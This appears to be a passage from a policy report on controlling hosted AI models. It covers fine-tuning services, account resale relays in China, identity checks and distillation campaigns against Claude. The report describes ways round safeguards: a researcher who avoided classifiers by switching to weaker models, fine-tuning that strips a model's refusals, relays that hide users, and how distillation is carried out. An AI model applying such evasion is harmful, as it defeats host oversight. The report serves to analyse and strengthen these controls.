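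*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic may have banned others for the same reason, but the gap between 832 and the millions of accounts banned overall suggests that very few bans are for serious hacking.

Anthropic also reports that users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and that it overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the number of appeals. That percentage doesn't measure how often its bans were wrong, because someone with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and an innocent customer may just go to a competitor.

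OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted more than 40 networks of related accounts since February 2024. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported two more groups, both probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write social media posts attacking American data centres and tariffs. One group's requests contained many terms used by Chinese police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its members worked for. Google also says it disables malicious users' accounts (e.g. Google, 2026).

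An inspector could not compare these companies by the totals they report, because one network may have hundreds of accounts and a company that searches harder will report more abuse. A company that reports none may have honest customers, or it may not have searched.

### Which rules can records support?

Usage records work best when a rule forbids an activity that a reviewer can recognize in the conversation. For example, if a host bans all help with making a listed virus spread more easily, the reviewer does not have to decide whether the scientist wants a vaccine or a weapon. The table applies this test to four possible rules.

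| Rule | What the record can show | What it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| No work to make listed viruses more dangerous | The virus and the proposed changes | Work that hides the name of the virus |
| No design of missile guidance | Guidance code and questions about test flights | That an "autopilot" is meant for a missile |
| No hacking without the owner's consent | The commands and often the target | Whether the owner consented |
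| No military use | Whatever the user says about the purpose | The user's employer and where the product goes |

Some evidence suggests that narrow rules work. Anthropic found a researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers blocked this subject on the stronger models, so he used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic judges that these models gave him limited, mostly clerical help. It has since added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

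A narrow rule also stops legitimate work. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the experiment it forbids. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot resolve this conflict in highly technical biology. It would offer the most advanced capabilities in that field only to vetted users, as it already does with Mythos.

A ban on "military use" is much harder to enforce from records. Armies use models to plan meals, translate letters and repair lorries, and almost none of this looks military. A civilian who writes about missiles may be a historian. Some armed forces are also approved customers, so even an obviously military conversation may be allowed. A government could replace the ban with a list of ministries and arms companies that hosts may not serve. That rule would be clearer, but hosts would have to know who was behind each account.

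The two kinds of rule can lead to different decisions about the same project. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which can cause months of severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated because of both the experiment and the institute, though it does not claim that the scientists meant harm. A rule against making the virus more dangerous would cover the experiment wherever it took place. Under a ban on military use, the two governments would first have to agree whether civilian scientists in a military laboratory were doing military work.

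## What do fine-tuning services show about the limits of hosting?

A host that reads its records is judging requests to a model whose behaviour it chose, but a host that sells fine-tuning also lets customers change that behaviour. This relaxes the control on modifying models, one of several Shevlane wanted, so the model an inspector tested in January may differ from the version a customer uses in June.

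### From training file to private model

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort letters into twelve kinds of claim. Its staff make a file of old letters, each labeled with the correct kind of claim. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

The insurer uploads the file, and the host can screen it before training begins. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4-era models, describes software that checks the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure.

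The insurer also chooses a base model and a training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the host adjusts the model until its answers resemble those in the file. In reinforcement fine-tuning, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the model writes several answers to each question, a grader defined by the customer scores them, and the training shifts the model towards high-scoring answers. The host would have to examine the grader as well as the questions to know what the model was learning to say.

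Fine-tuning takes minutes or hours. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small set of numbers used to adjust them, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can write the change to this block as the product of two thin blocks, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A host can therefore keep many customers' changes beside a single copy of the base model and delete one customer's version without affecting the others.

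Before the insurer can use its new version, the host tests it. OpenAI checks 13 categories of harm, such as threats and instructions for self-harm, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model for the same purpose, and customers can't change the pass mark. None of OpenAI's categories is specifically about weapons or hacking. The nearest, "illicit", covers advice on illicit acts, and OpenAI's example is shoplifting. A model that had become much better at writing missile guidance software might pass, because the tests check for harmful content rather than new skills.

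If the model passes, it gets its own name, and the insurer sends requests to it as it would to any other hosted model. The host can log and filter those requests as usual.

### What the customer gets, and what stays behind

OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes several benefits of fine-tuning for customers. The model can learn from more examples than would fit in one request, and it follows a required format more consistently. Requests can also be shorter. If the insurer no longer sends 2,000 tokens of instructions with each of a million letters, it avoids paying for two billion tokens. A small, cheap model may also learn to do one narrow job well enough to replace a large model.

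The host keeps the original weights and the customer's changes to them. It can also stop running the altered version at any time.

If the insurer had downloaded an open-weight model instead, nobody would have screened its training examples or tested the result, and the insurer could run the altered model for as long as it liked. Cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models for customers. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models among the additions. As with hosting in general, checks on a fine-tuning service matter most for models that people cannot download.

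### When the model's own refusals weaken

Even a careful host cannot rely on screening alone. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, found that checking training examples or answers one at a time cannot rule out harm that appears only when they are taken together. A training file that passes these checks is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on it is safe.

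A developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them again. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model but that controls outside it can persist. He treats people who fine-tune models as a separate class of adversary from ordinary users.

Safeguard classifiers are one such outside control. They are separate programs, so fine-tuning the model doesn't change them, and they can still block a forbidden answer that the altered model would write. But they are no better than before at distinguishing a film crew's tracking software from an attack drone's. If fine-tuning has also made the model more capable, a classifier's mistake could do more harm.

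The host can also review the account, and fine-tuning makes this easier. A customer who uploads a thousand examples reveals more about what they want than one who asks a single question. There are also far fewer training jobs than requests, so people have time to review a larger share of them. But the evidence may not last. Microsoft does not store training data for its safety evaluation and logs only whether the finished model is fit to deploy, and it lets customers delete the files they uploaded. A later inspector might find the result of the evaluation but not the data behind it.

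Finally, the host can delete the altered model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and every fine-tuned version of them will stop working that day. This is a routine retirement, but a host could do the same in an emergency.

### What a host can do, and what it costs

A host gets the most protection by refusing to fine-tune its strongest models for customers, because then there are no customers' versions to test or trace. But refusing disadvantages people with specialized work. OpenAI suggests reinforcement fine-tuning for medical diagnosis and for finding relevant passages in case law. A hospital that cannot fine-tune the best model may decide that a weaker open-weight model, trained on the hospital's own data, is good enough, and the host then cannot monitor that work.

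The host could instead serve only customers it has vetted. The hospital would keep the service, and the host would have fewer jobs to review and know more about each. Vetting takes staff time and tends to favour large organizations that can produce the right documents. It also does little to stop a rogue employee of a trusted customer.

Retesting each version before anyone uses it helps even when the customer is honest, because training can change a model in ways the customer never intended. But a pass doesn't rule out rare failures, or failures on subjects the test left out. If a model gives no forbidden answers to 300 randomly chosen test questions, the host can be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than 1% of such questions, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

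Thorough tests are also expensive. Suppose customers order 10,000 altered versions a year. Automated tests at $20 each would cost $200,000. If a specialist in weapons or hacking instead spent 40 hours on each version at $100 an hour, the tests would cost $40 million. A host could afford the $200,000 to test 50 versions this way, but could hardly afford to test 10,000. Retesting therefore works best with vetting, which keeps the number of versions small enough to test properly.

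Limits on data and methods are less burdensome. A host could cap the size of training files or offer only supervised fine-tuning, which would make jobs easier to review. But OpenAI sees improvements from as few as 50 to 100 examples, so a size cap low enough to prevent any important change would also make the service useless to the insurer.

### Who can fine-tune which models

In 2026 OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can order new training until 6 January 2027. OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the closure, so we should not count it as a safety measure. OpenAI could also still offer fine-tuning to large customers through private arrangements.

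Microsoft has kept more of its service open than OpenAI. In February 2026, it told customers they could continue fine-tuning GPT-4o after 31 March only if they had started by then. It planned to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI will shut down its own versions. A promise by OpenAI alone would therefore not cover every altered copy of an OpenAI model.

On 30 May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a preview to what it calls "gated" general availability, meaning customers must apply for approval. This is the vetted-customer option in practice, though Microsoft's announcement contains no criteria for approval.

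Anthropic said in its documentation in April 2026 that its API did not offer fine-tuning, but invited interested customers to ask their contact at the company. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover fine-tuning services that it "may offer". Anthropic has allowed some fine-tuning before. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the service for Anthropic's most compact model at the time. Amazon also offers fine-tuning of its own Nova models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

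| Service | Models in its documentation | Who may order fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, some open-weight models | Azure customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o | Customers who began by 31 March 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Anthropic | None on its API | Customers may ask |
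| AWS | Amazon's Nova models, among others | AWS customers |

GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in the table, and OpenAI will remove the ordinary version from its own API on 11 December 2026, recommending GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. So OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic advertise no fine-tuning of their newest closed models. They would give up little today by promising not to offer it, but without such a promise they can start whenever customers will pay enough.

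### A register of altered models

A state that promised to keep its models hosted would also need to account for altered versions of them. Otherwise, an inspector could approve the base model while a ministry used a version that had been trained not to refuse requests.

The simplest remedy is a register with an entry for every version, and hosts already collect much of the information it would need. The table compares what an inspector would want with the sample job record that OpenAI shows its customers.

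| What the register needs | What OpenAI's sample record contains |
|---|---|
| The model it was made from | The base model's name |
| The training data and method | The file's identifier, the method and its settings |
| Who ordered it | A code for the organization |
| Test results | Nothing; OpenAI keeps these with the job's other events |
| Where it runs and who can use it | Nothing |
| When someone deleted it, and why | Nothing |

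The entry should also include a fingerprint of the altered weights, a short code computed from the weight file that changes if the file does. An inspector could then recognize a version without receiving a copy. The fingerprint alone would not prove that the registered version is the one answering requests.

Some versions would be easy to miss. Microsoft keeps the three most recent versions from each job, and customers can use any of them or train it further. A customer who trained all three again, and then all nine results, would have 39 versions from 13 jobs. Customers can also copy versions between subscriptions. If nobody uses a version for 15 days, Microsoft takes it out of service but keeps the model, which the customer can redeploy at any time. The register would therefore have to cover stored versions as well as running ones, and keep each entry after the model is deleted.

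It would also need to record locations. Under Microsoft's cheaper "Global" option, the company copies data and weights to whichever region does the training. In April 2026, Microsoft made this option available for o4-mini to customers in more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026). A state that had promised to keep a model's weights in two named data centres could break that promise through an ordinary training job.

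Each version would need tests tied to what the agreement forbids. If the agreement forbids help with missile guidance, the host should give the base model and the altered version the same guidance problems, compare their scores, and check whether the altered version still refuses what the base model refuses. Microsoft already runs its safety evaluations on intermediate versions when a customer pauses training, so testing more than the finished model is practical. The states would have to agree beforehand how large a change should block a version, or the host could decide after seeing the result.

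Someone must also decide who may order a fine-tuned model. Microsoft lets an ordinary user train a model but allows only an "owner" to deploy it. Because the customer assigns both roles, this rule can stop a company's junior staff from deploying a model without permission, but it does little to protect outsiders from the company itself. For the strongest models, an employee of the host who has no sales targets should have to approve each order.

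Companies' existing safety policies are a poor guide to who that person would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the policies often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An agreement would have to name the responsible office and require its signature in the register. The same rule should apply to versions the host makes for its own staff or its government, which a register built only from customers' orders would omit.

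For outside customers, the rule also depends on knowing who placed the order, but the organization code in a job record identifies only an account.

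## What does the resale of accounts show about who is using a model?

When a customer opens an account, the host learns who registered it and who pays, but not who types the requests. Usually this is the same person. But in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models, a large trade supplies access to them through relays, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". These servers pool many accounts and forward other people's requests through them, so the host sees only the relay.

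If two governments agreed that no host may serve certain weapons institutes, an engineer at one of those institutes could still buy access from a relay. The host would then log his requests under someone else's name.

### How Anthropic tightened its rules

Anthropic first restricted access by country. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that by September 2025, companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already could not use its commercial services. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studied the resale market in 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that anyone registering an account needed a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a matching billing address.

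A Chinese company could still open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this loophole on paper by prohibiting use by any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that their subsidiaries could use Claude to develop rival models. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

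To apply its rule, Anthropic has to know who owns a customer's shares, and a list of company names, a phone number and a credit card do not reveal that. Suppose a Chinese company owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in Dublin. Multiplying the two shares gives the Chinese company 56% of the Dublin firm, which is over the limit. If the holding company owned only 60% of the firm, the Chinese company's share would be 48%, but it would still control both businesses. Anthropic could refuse the firm in that case too, because its rule also covers ownership structures that give a restricted region control.

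In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that Anthropic said this would apply to a "small number of cases". Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users may be asked when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

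Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail from its age checks, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*. This is better for privacy, but it would leave an inspector with nothing to examine. An identity check at least leaves a record that connects an account to a face.

Anthropic has since added checks on businesses. An applicant must supply the organization's legal name, address and registration number, along with their own photo ID. A registration number shows only that a company exists, and the listed requirements do not include the names of its owners. Anthropic may look up the owners itself, but many countries do not publish them.

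### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI also keeps its services out of China, but it is less strict about Chinese ownership. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

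The think tank cites a *Financial Times* report that both companies had supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to the Chinese military. That list limits what the Pentagon itself may buy, and the sales were legal.

The same subsidiary in Singapore could therefore be a legitimate customer of Google and a prohibited user at Anthropic. Google's approach has some merit, because a subsidiary that signs a contract in its own name is identified in the host's records, while one that is turned away may come back through a relay. A known customer can still misuse a model. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation.

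These are mostly the companies' own rules. Apart from the brief order of June 2026, the US government has largely let each company decide whom to serve, as the Atlantic Council points out. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) is therefore misleading when it attributes the ban on Chinese users to the government.

### Who sells access, and who buys it

Most people in the relay market do only one or two jobs. Qian describes merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk, other businesses that supply phone numbers and payment cards, and operators who run the relays. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and repackage it for individuals. If a host bans one operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and another operator can take over.

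The sellers advertise openly on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and take payment through WeChat and Alipay. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary office building in Beijing's university district sold Chinese customers access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

Qian argues that American officials are wrong to treat relays as a tool that a few Chinese laboratories built for distillation. The customers she describes include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies. Most of them seem to want help with their work, which relays provide without requiring a foreign credit card. Part of her account rests on informal conversations, and she has no count of customers by type. But relays advertise openly, which fits a mass market much better than a secret programme.

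Price is another attraction. Relays typically charge one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and Qian puts the discount at 70 to 90%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, puts Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens through the most reputable relays, compared with $4.20 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Nobody has verified these prices, but if they are typical, Chinese developers pay less than twice as much for the American model as for the Chinese one.

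Relays can charge so little partly because they pay less than list price. They resell free trial credit and unused allowances, and split one flat-rate subscription among several people. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. An operator can save more by secretly supplying a cheaper model.

The operator can also sell the conversations. Every prompt and answer passes through the relay, and records of programmers solving real problems with Claude would be useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit came from selling these records. She found datasets of Claude's reasoning online with no clear source, but no proof that relays had supplied them. If the developers are right, a student who uses a relay for cheap homework help may be contributing to distillation without knowing it.

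China's government has its own objections to relays. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security cautioned developers about them in June. The ministry's concerns included weak encryption, swapped models and retained data, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. Relays are generally illegal in China because AI services there must register and pass a security assessment, but Qian found that the authorities rarely punished small ones.

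Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets it suspected of links to China rose in the days after American companies released new models. This could mean that laboratories were rushing to copy the new models, or only that programmers wanted to try them. Chainalysis says it cannot confirm the cause from its data.

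### Do customers get the model they paid for?

Qian reports that researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 relay services and found widespread swapping of models. But in the study itself, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services and tested only three, and they did not test any Claude models.

They found the services through academic papers. Among papers from two AI conferences in 2024, they identified 92 projects that had published their code and used language models through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) had used at least one unofficial service. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and ended up with 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, four of which have since closed.

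In tests in late 2025, the researchers bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each of the three services, making 24 combinations. They sent each one a set of questions chosen to bring out differences between models, then compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers best matched a different model from the one on sale. For example, two services sold GPT-5 but supplied answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China.

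When the researchers tested the method on models whose identity they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. In four of the 11, however, the answers matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a seller trying to cheat customers would have little reason to provide.

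In the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37% through the three services. The fingerprint test identified the right model at all three, although Qian presents the drop as evidence of swapping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the operators had the model do less reasoning to save money, but they could not confirm it.

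Swapping also keeps some requests out of the host's log. If a relay sends a request for GPT-5 to another model on its own machines, OpenAI never receives it. A user who asked about missile guidance would believe he had consulted GPT-5, but OpenAI would have no record of the conversation.

### How many relays are there?

The largest count comes from the security firm Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the firm's researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later found more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first group ran one of two free programs by the same developer. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down the market by removing the relays it hosted.

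These numbers do not measure how many people use relays, because a server may have thousands of customers or belong to a programmer who shares it with two friends. Qian notes that some developers build their own relays because they do not trust the commercial ones.

Team Cymru also measured traffic through one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than seven terabytes. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and receiving about 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1.

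The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they could not read the requests or answers and did not claim to have found distillation. Team Cymru sells security services, so it benefits if companies worry about relays, but it was careful on this point.

Ordinary programming could easily produce such a ratio. Programs that use an API commonly resend the whole conversation with every request. Suppose a coding assistant starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. Over 20 steps, the assistant sends 780,000 tokens and receives 10,000, a ratio of 78 to 1. Someone who uploads long reports and asks for short summaries would also send far more than they receive.

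The ratio of uploaded to downloaded text is poor evidence for or against distillation. The simplest kind of distillation would tend to produce more downloaded than uploaded text, since a laboratory can get long answers by asking short questions. But a laboratory copying Claude's programming skills would produce much the same traffic as a programmer, and one using Claude to grade its own model's answers would also upload a lot and download little. And 1.4 gigabytes is still a great deal of text to train on.

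The 17 relays may not be typical either. Across the larger cluster, customers uploaded only about twice as much as they downloaded. 81 gigabytes is less than 1% of the 14 terabytes they sent, so most of their traffic presumably went to other models or took a less direct route.

### What a relay does to the log

When a relay forwards a request without changing it, the host still receives the full text but no longer knows who is asking. The host's safeguard classifiers can still block a question about nerve agents, whoever asked it, and an inspector can still read the model's answers in the host's log.

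| What an inspector wants to know | Customer with their own account | Customer behind a relay |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask, and what was the answer? | In the log | In the log, if the relay forwarded the request |
| Who is the user? | Usually the account holder | Unknown |
| Where is the user? | Often clear from the internet address | The address is the relay's |
| What else has the user asked? | Mostly in the same account | Scattered among accounts and mixed with other people's requests |
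| Does closing the account stop the user? | Until they open another | Hardly, because the relay uses another account |

Losing the user's history most weakens the methods hosts use to detect weapons work. A host that looks for a pattern across twenty requests needs to know that they came from one person. A relay can spread one person's requests over several accounts just by sharing out the work, even if no one intends to hide a project. The orthopoxvirus grant application reached Anthropic through an account of this kind.

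Large relay networks make it harder to tell who is using a model. Anthropic has found some that spread traffic across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms, according to SecurityBrief Asia. No single company therefore has all the records. Commsrisk reports that in February 2026 Anthropic also linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese laboratories.

Sometimes an account's owner did not send the requests logged under its name. Microsoft (2026) investigated attacks on companies' AI systems that exposed the companies' keys for reaching model providers. A thief with such a key can send requests that the host will record as the company's. An inspector who found weapons questions in a hospital's account would need to rule this out before accusing the hospital.

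Relay operators and payment companies may still have the missing information. The most common relay software has user accounts and bills each user separately, so an operator can often tell which customer sent which request. WeChat and Alipay have records of who paid. Anthropic cannot demand these records, but the Chinese government probably could. Under an agreement between the two countries, China might therefore be able to identify some users whom the American host could not, though it could also withhold their names.

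### Would stricter checks help?

Checking everyone's identity would stop some people and raise relays' costs, but how much it raises them depends on how quickly the host catches the relays. Suppose a relay pays $30 for a verified identity. That adds 1% to its costs if the account handles $3,000 worth of requests before the host bans it, but 50% if the host bans it after $60 worth. Identity checks therefore do little good unless the host also monitors accounts after verifying them.

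A price of $30 is plausible. Qian points to an earlier black market around Worldcoin, a project that verified people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less. She also reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents now travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete identity checks for someone else.

The trade can badly hurt these people, because buyers can reuse their documents and face scans to open fraudulent bank accounts, and the police may come looking for the person in the photograph. It also makes the host's log more misleading. An inspector knows that an unverified account could belong to anyone, but an account with a genuine passport may lead the inspector to a person in Nairobi who has never used Claude.

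Selective checks avoid some of this harm by affecting fewer people, but they also miss more. Qian mentions that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without anyone asking for her ID. Anthropic has tried other signals, including a system for detecting account abuse in Asian time zones, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Anthropic said it would remove this system because it had developed other methods. Time zones are a crude signal because a relay's customer in Shanghai is in the same time zone as legitimate customers in Singapore.

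Business owners can evade checks by moving their operations. The Atlantic Council compares AI companies' customers with spyware makers, who have set up subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls at home. It recommends that resellers and business customers throughout the chain disclose their real owners, and that governments track the people who run restricted companies as well as the companies' names. These measures would help with a subsidiary that buys openly but would do little about an anonymous relay, whose operator is already breaking the rules.

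A host could instead try to reduce demand for resold accounts. Zhang and colleagues suggest lower prices for academics, sponsored access for researchers, and joint projects in which a colleague in a supported country sends the requests. The host could then identify each student who leaves a relay for a legitimate account, and the remaining relay traffic would be easier to search. But Anthropic excludes Chinese companies because it fears they will help the Chinese state or train competing models, and these measures would require it to accept more of that risk.

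For the most dangerous capabilities, thoroughly vetting a few customers seems more promising than quickly checking millions. A host with a few hundred approved partners can call them, sign contracts with them and ask about unusual use, although someone may still steal a partner's access key.

### What US law requires

The United States has gone further in regulating remote access to chips than in requiring checks on the users of hosted models. The export rule of November 2026 requires a licence to knowingly supply Chinese companies and their subsidiaries with more than a set amount of computing. The rule addresses a concern of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which argues that China depends on foreign cloud computing because it cannot make enough advanced chips, and that gaps in US policy have allowed this. But a relay's customers don't need to rent chips, because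 they buy a model's answers.

For hosted models, the US government has mostly offered to help companies protect themselves. A White House memorandum of April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the memorandum previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold those responsible accountable. The Atlantic Council's proposal that AI resellers disclose their owners was still a recommendation in July.

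Congress may act, though probably not soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by members of both parties for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill, following criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China. According to the roundup, Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

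## How long does hosting keep a capability from spreading?

A laboratory that buys enough of a hosted model's answers through relays can use them to distil the model, so a capability can spread even if the host never gives anyone the weights. It can also spread if someone steals the weights, or if another developer builds a model with similar abilities and publishes it. A host can defend against distillation and theft, but it cannot stop a competitor from publishing. Hosting therefore delays the spread of a capability, and its value as a control depends on how long the delay lasts.

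### Training on another model's answers

Suppose a laboratory wants its own model, the student, to write software as well as Claude, the teacher. It sends Claude 100,000 programming tasks, saves the answers and trains the student on them. At each point in an answer, the student gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the token Claude wrote more likely, by reducing the sum of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the student gave to Claude's token. A token with p = 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one with p = 0.9 adds 0.1. After enough examples, the student handles such tasks much as Claude would, including many it has never seen.

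In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2015, the student model learns from all of the teacher model's probabilities. The student learns more from seeing that the teacher gave one word 70% and another 25% than from seeing only the word it chose. API customers usually see only the chosen words, so they need more examples.

A laboratory can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests in which Claude graded answers against a list of criteria. The laboratory can then have its own model generate many answers and train it on the grades, as in reinforcement fine-tuning. Other laboratories may want the teacher to generate tens of thousands of tasks to train their models on.

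None of these methods copies the teacher's weights or internal design. The laboratory still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it, and the student learns mainly about the subjects covered by the questions put to the teacher. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

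The teacher's safeguards probably won't transfer either. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals, and the laboratory training it can delete those. But the host's classifiers limit what the laboratory can collect. If Claude never explains how to make a nerve agent, nobody can train a student on its explanation. This protection is weaker for hacking, because much of what a hacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which the host sells to everyone.

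### Sixteen million exchanges

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
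| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, and the use of tools and computers | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The average account made about 670 exchanges. Spread over a month, that would be 22 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore do little unless it was low enough to annoy honest customers. If Anthropic had capped every account at 200 exchanges, the laboratories would have needed 80,000 accounts. At $30 for a verified identity, the price assumed earlier for relays, the cap would have raised the cost of identities from $720,000 to $2.4 million, which is substantial but affordable for a well-funded laboratory.

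Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts, all about the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. The search was harder because the laboratories bought access through relay networks. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

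Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, and that other companies saw the same actors in some cases. But its announcement omits the IP addresses and metadata, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Tracing an account to a DeepSeek researcher doesn't prove distillation, since 150 engineers who each used Claude 1,000 times for their own programming would account for all 150,000 exchanges. The content of the requests is better evidence of distillation. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is useful for training a model but an unusual request from a programmer.

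The MiniMax case shows how quickly a distiller can react to a new model. Anthropic detected the distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

These campaigns need not cost much. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million answers would contain 32 billion tokens. At $7.50 per million, the relay price quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.8, they would cost $240,000, plus the cost of input. Developers first train a large model on trillions of tokens, but 32 billion more could still matter a great deal, because a laboratory can choose them to teach the skills its model lacks.

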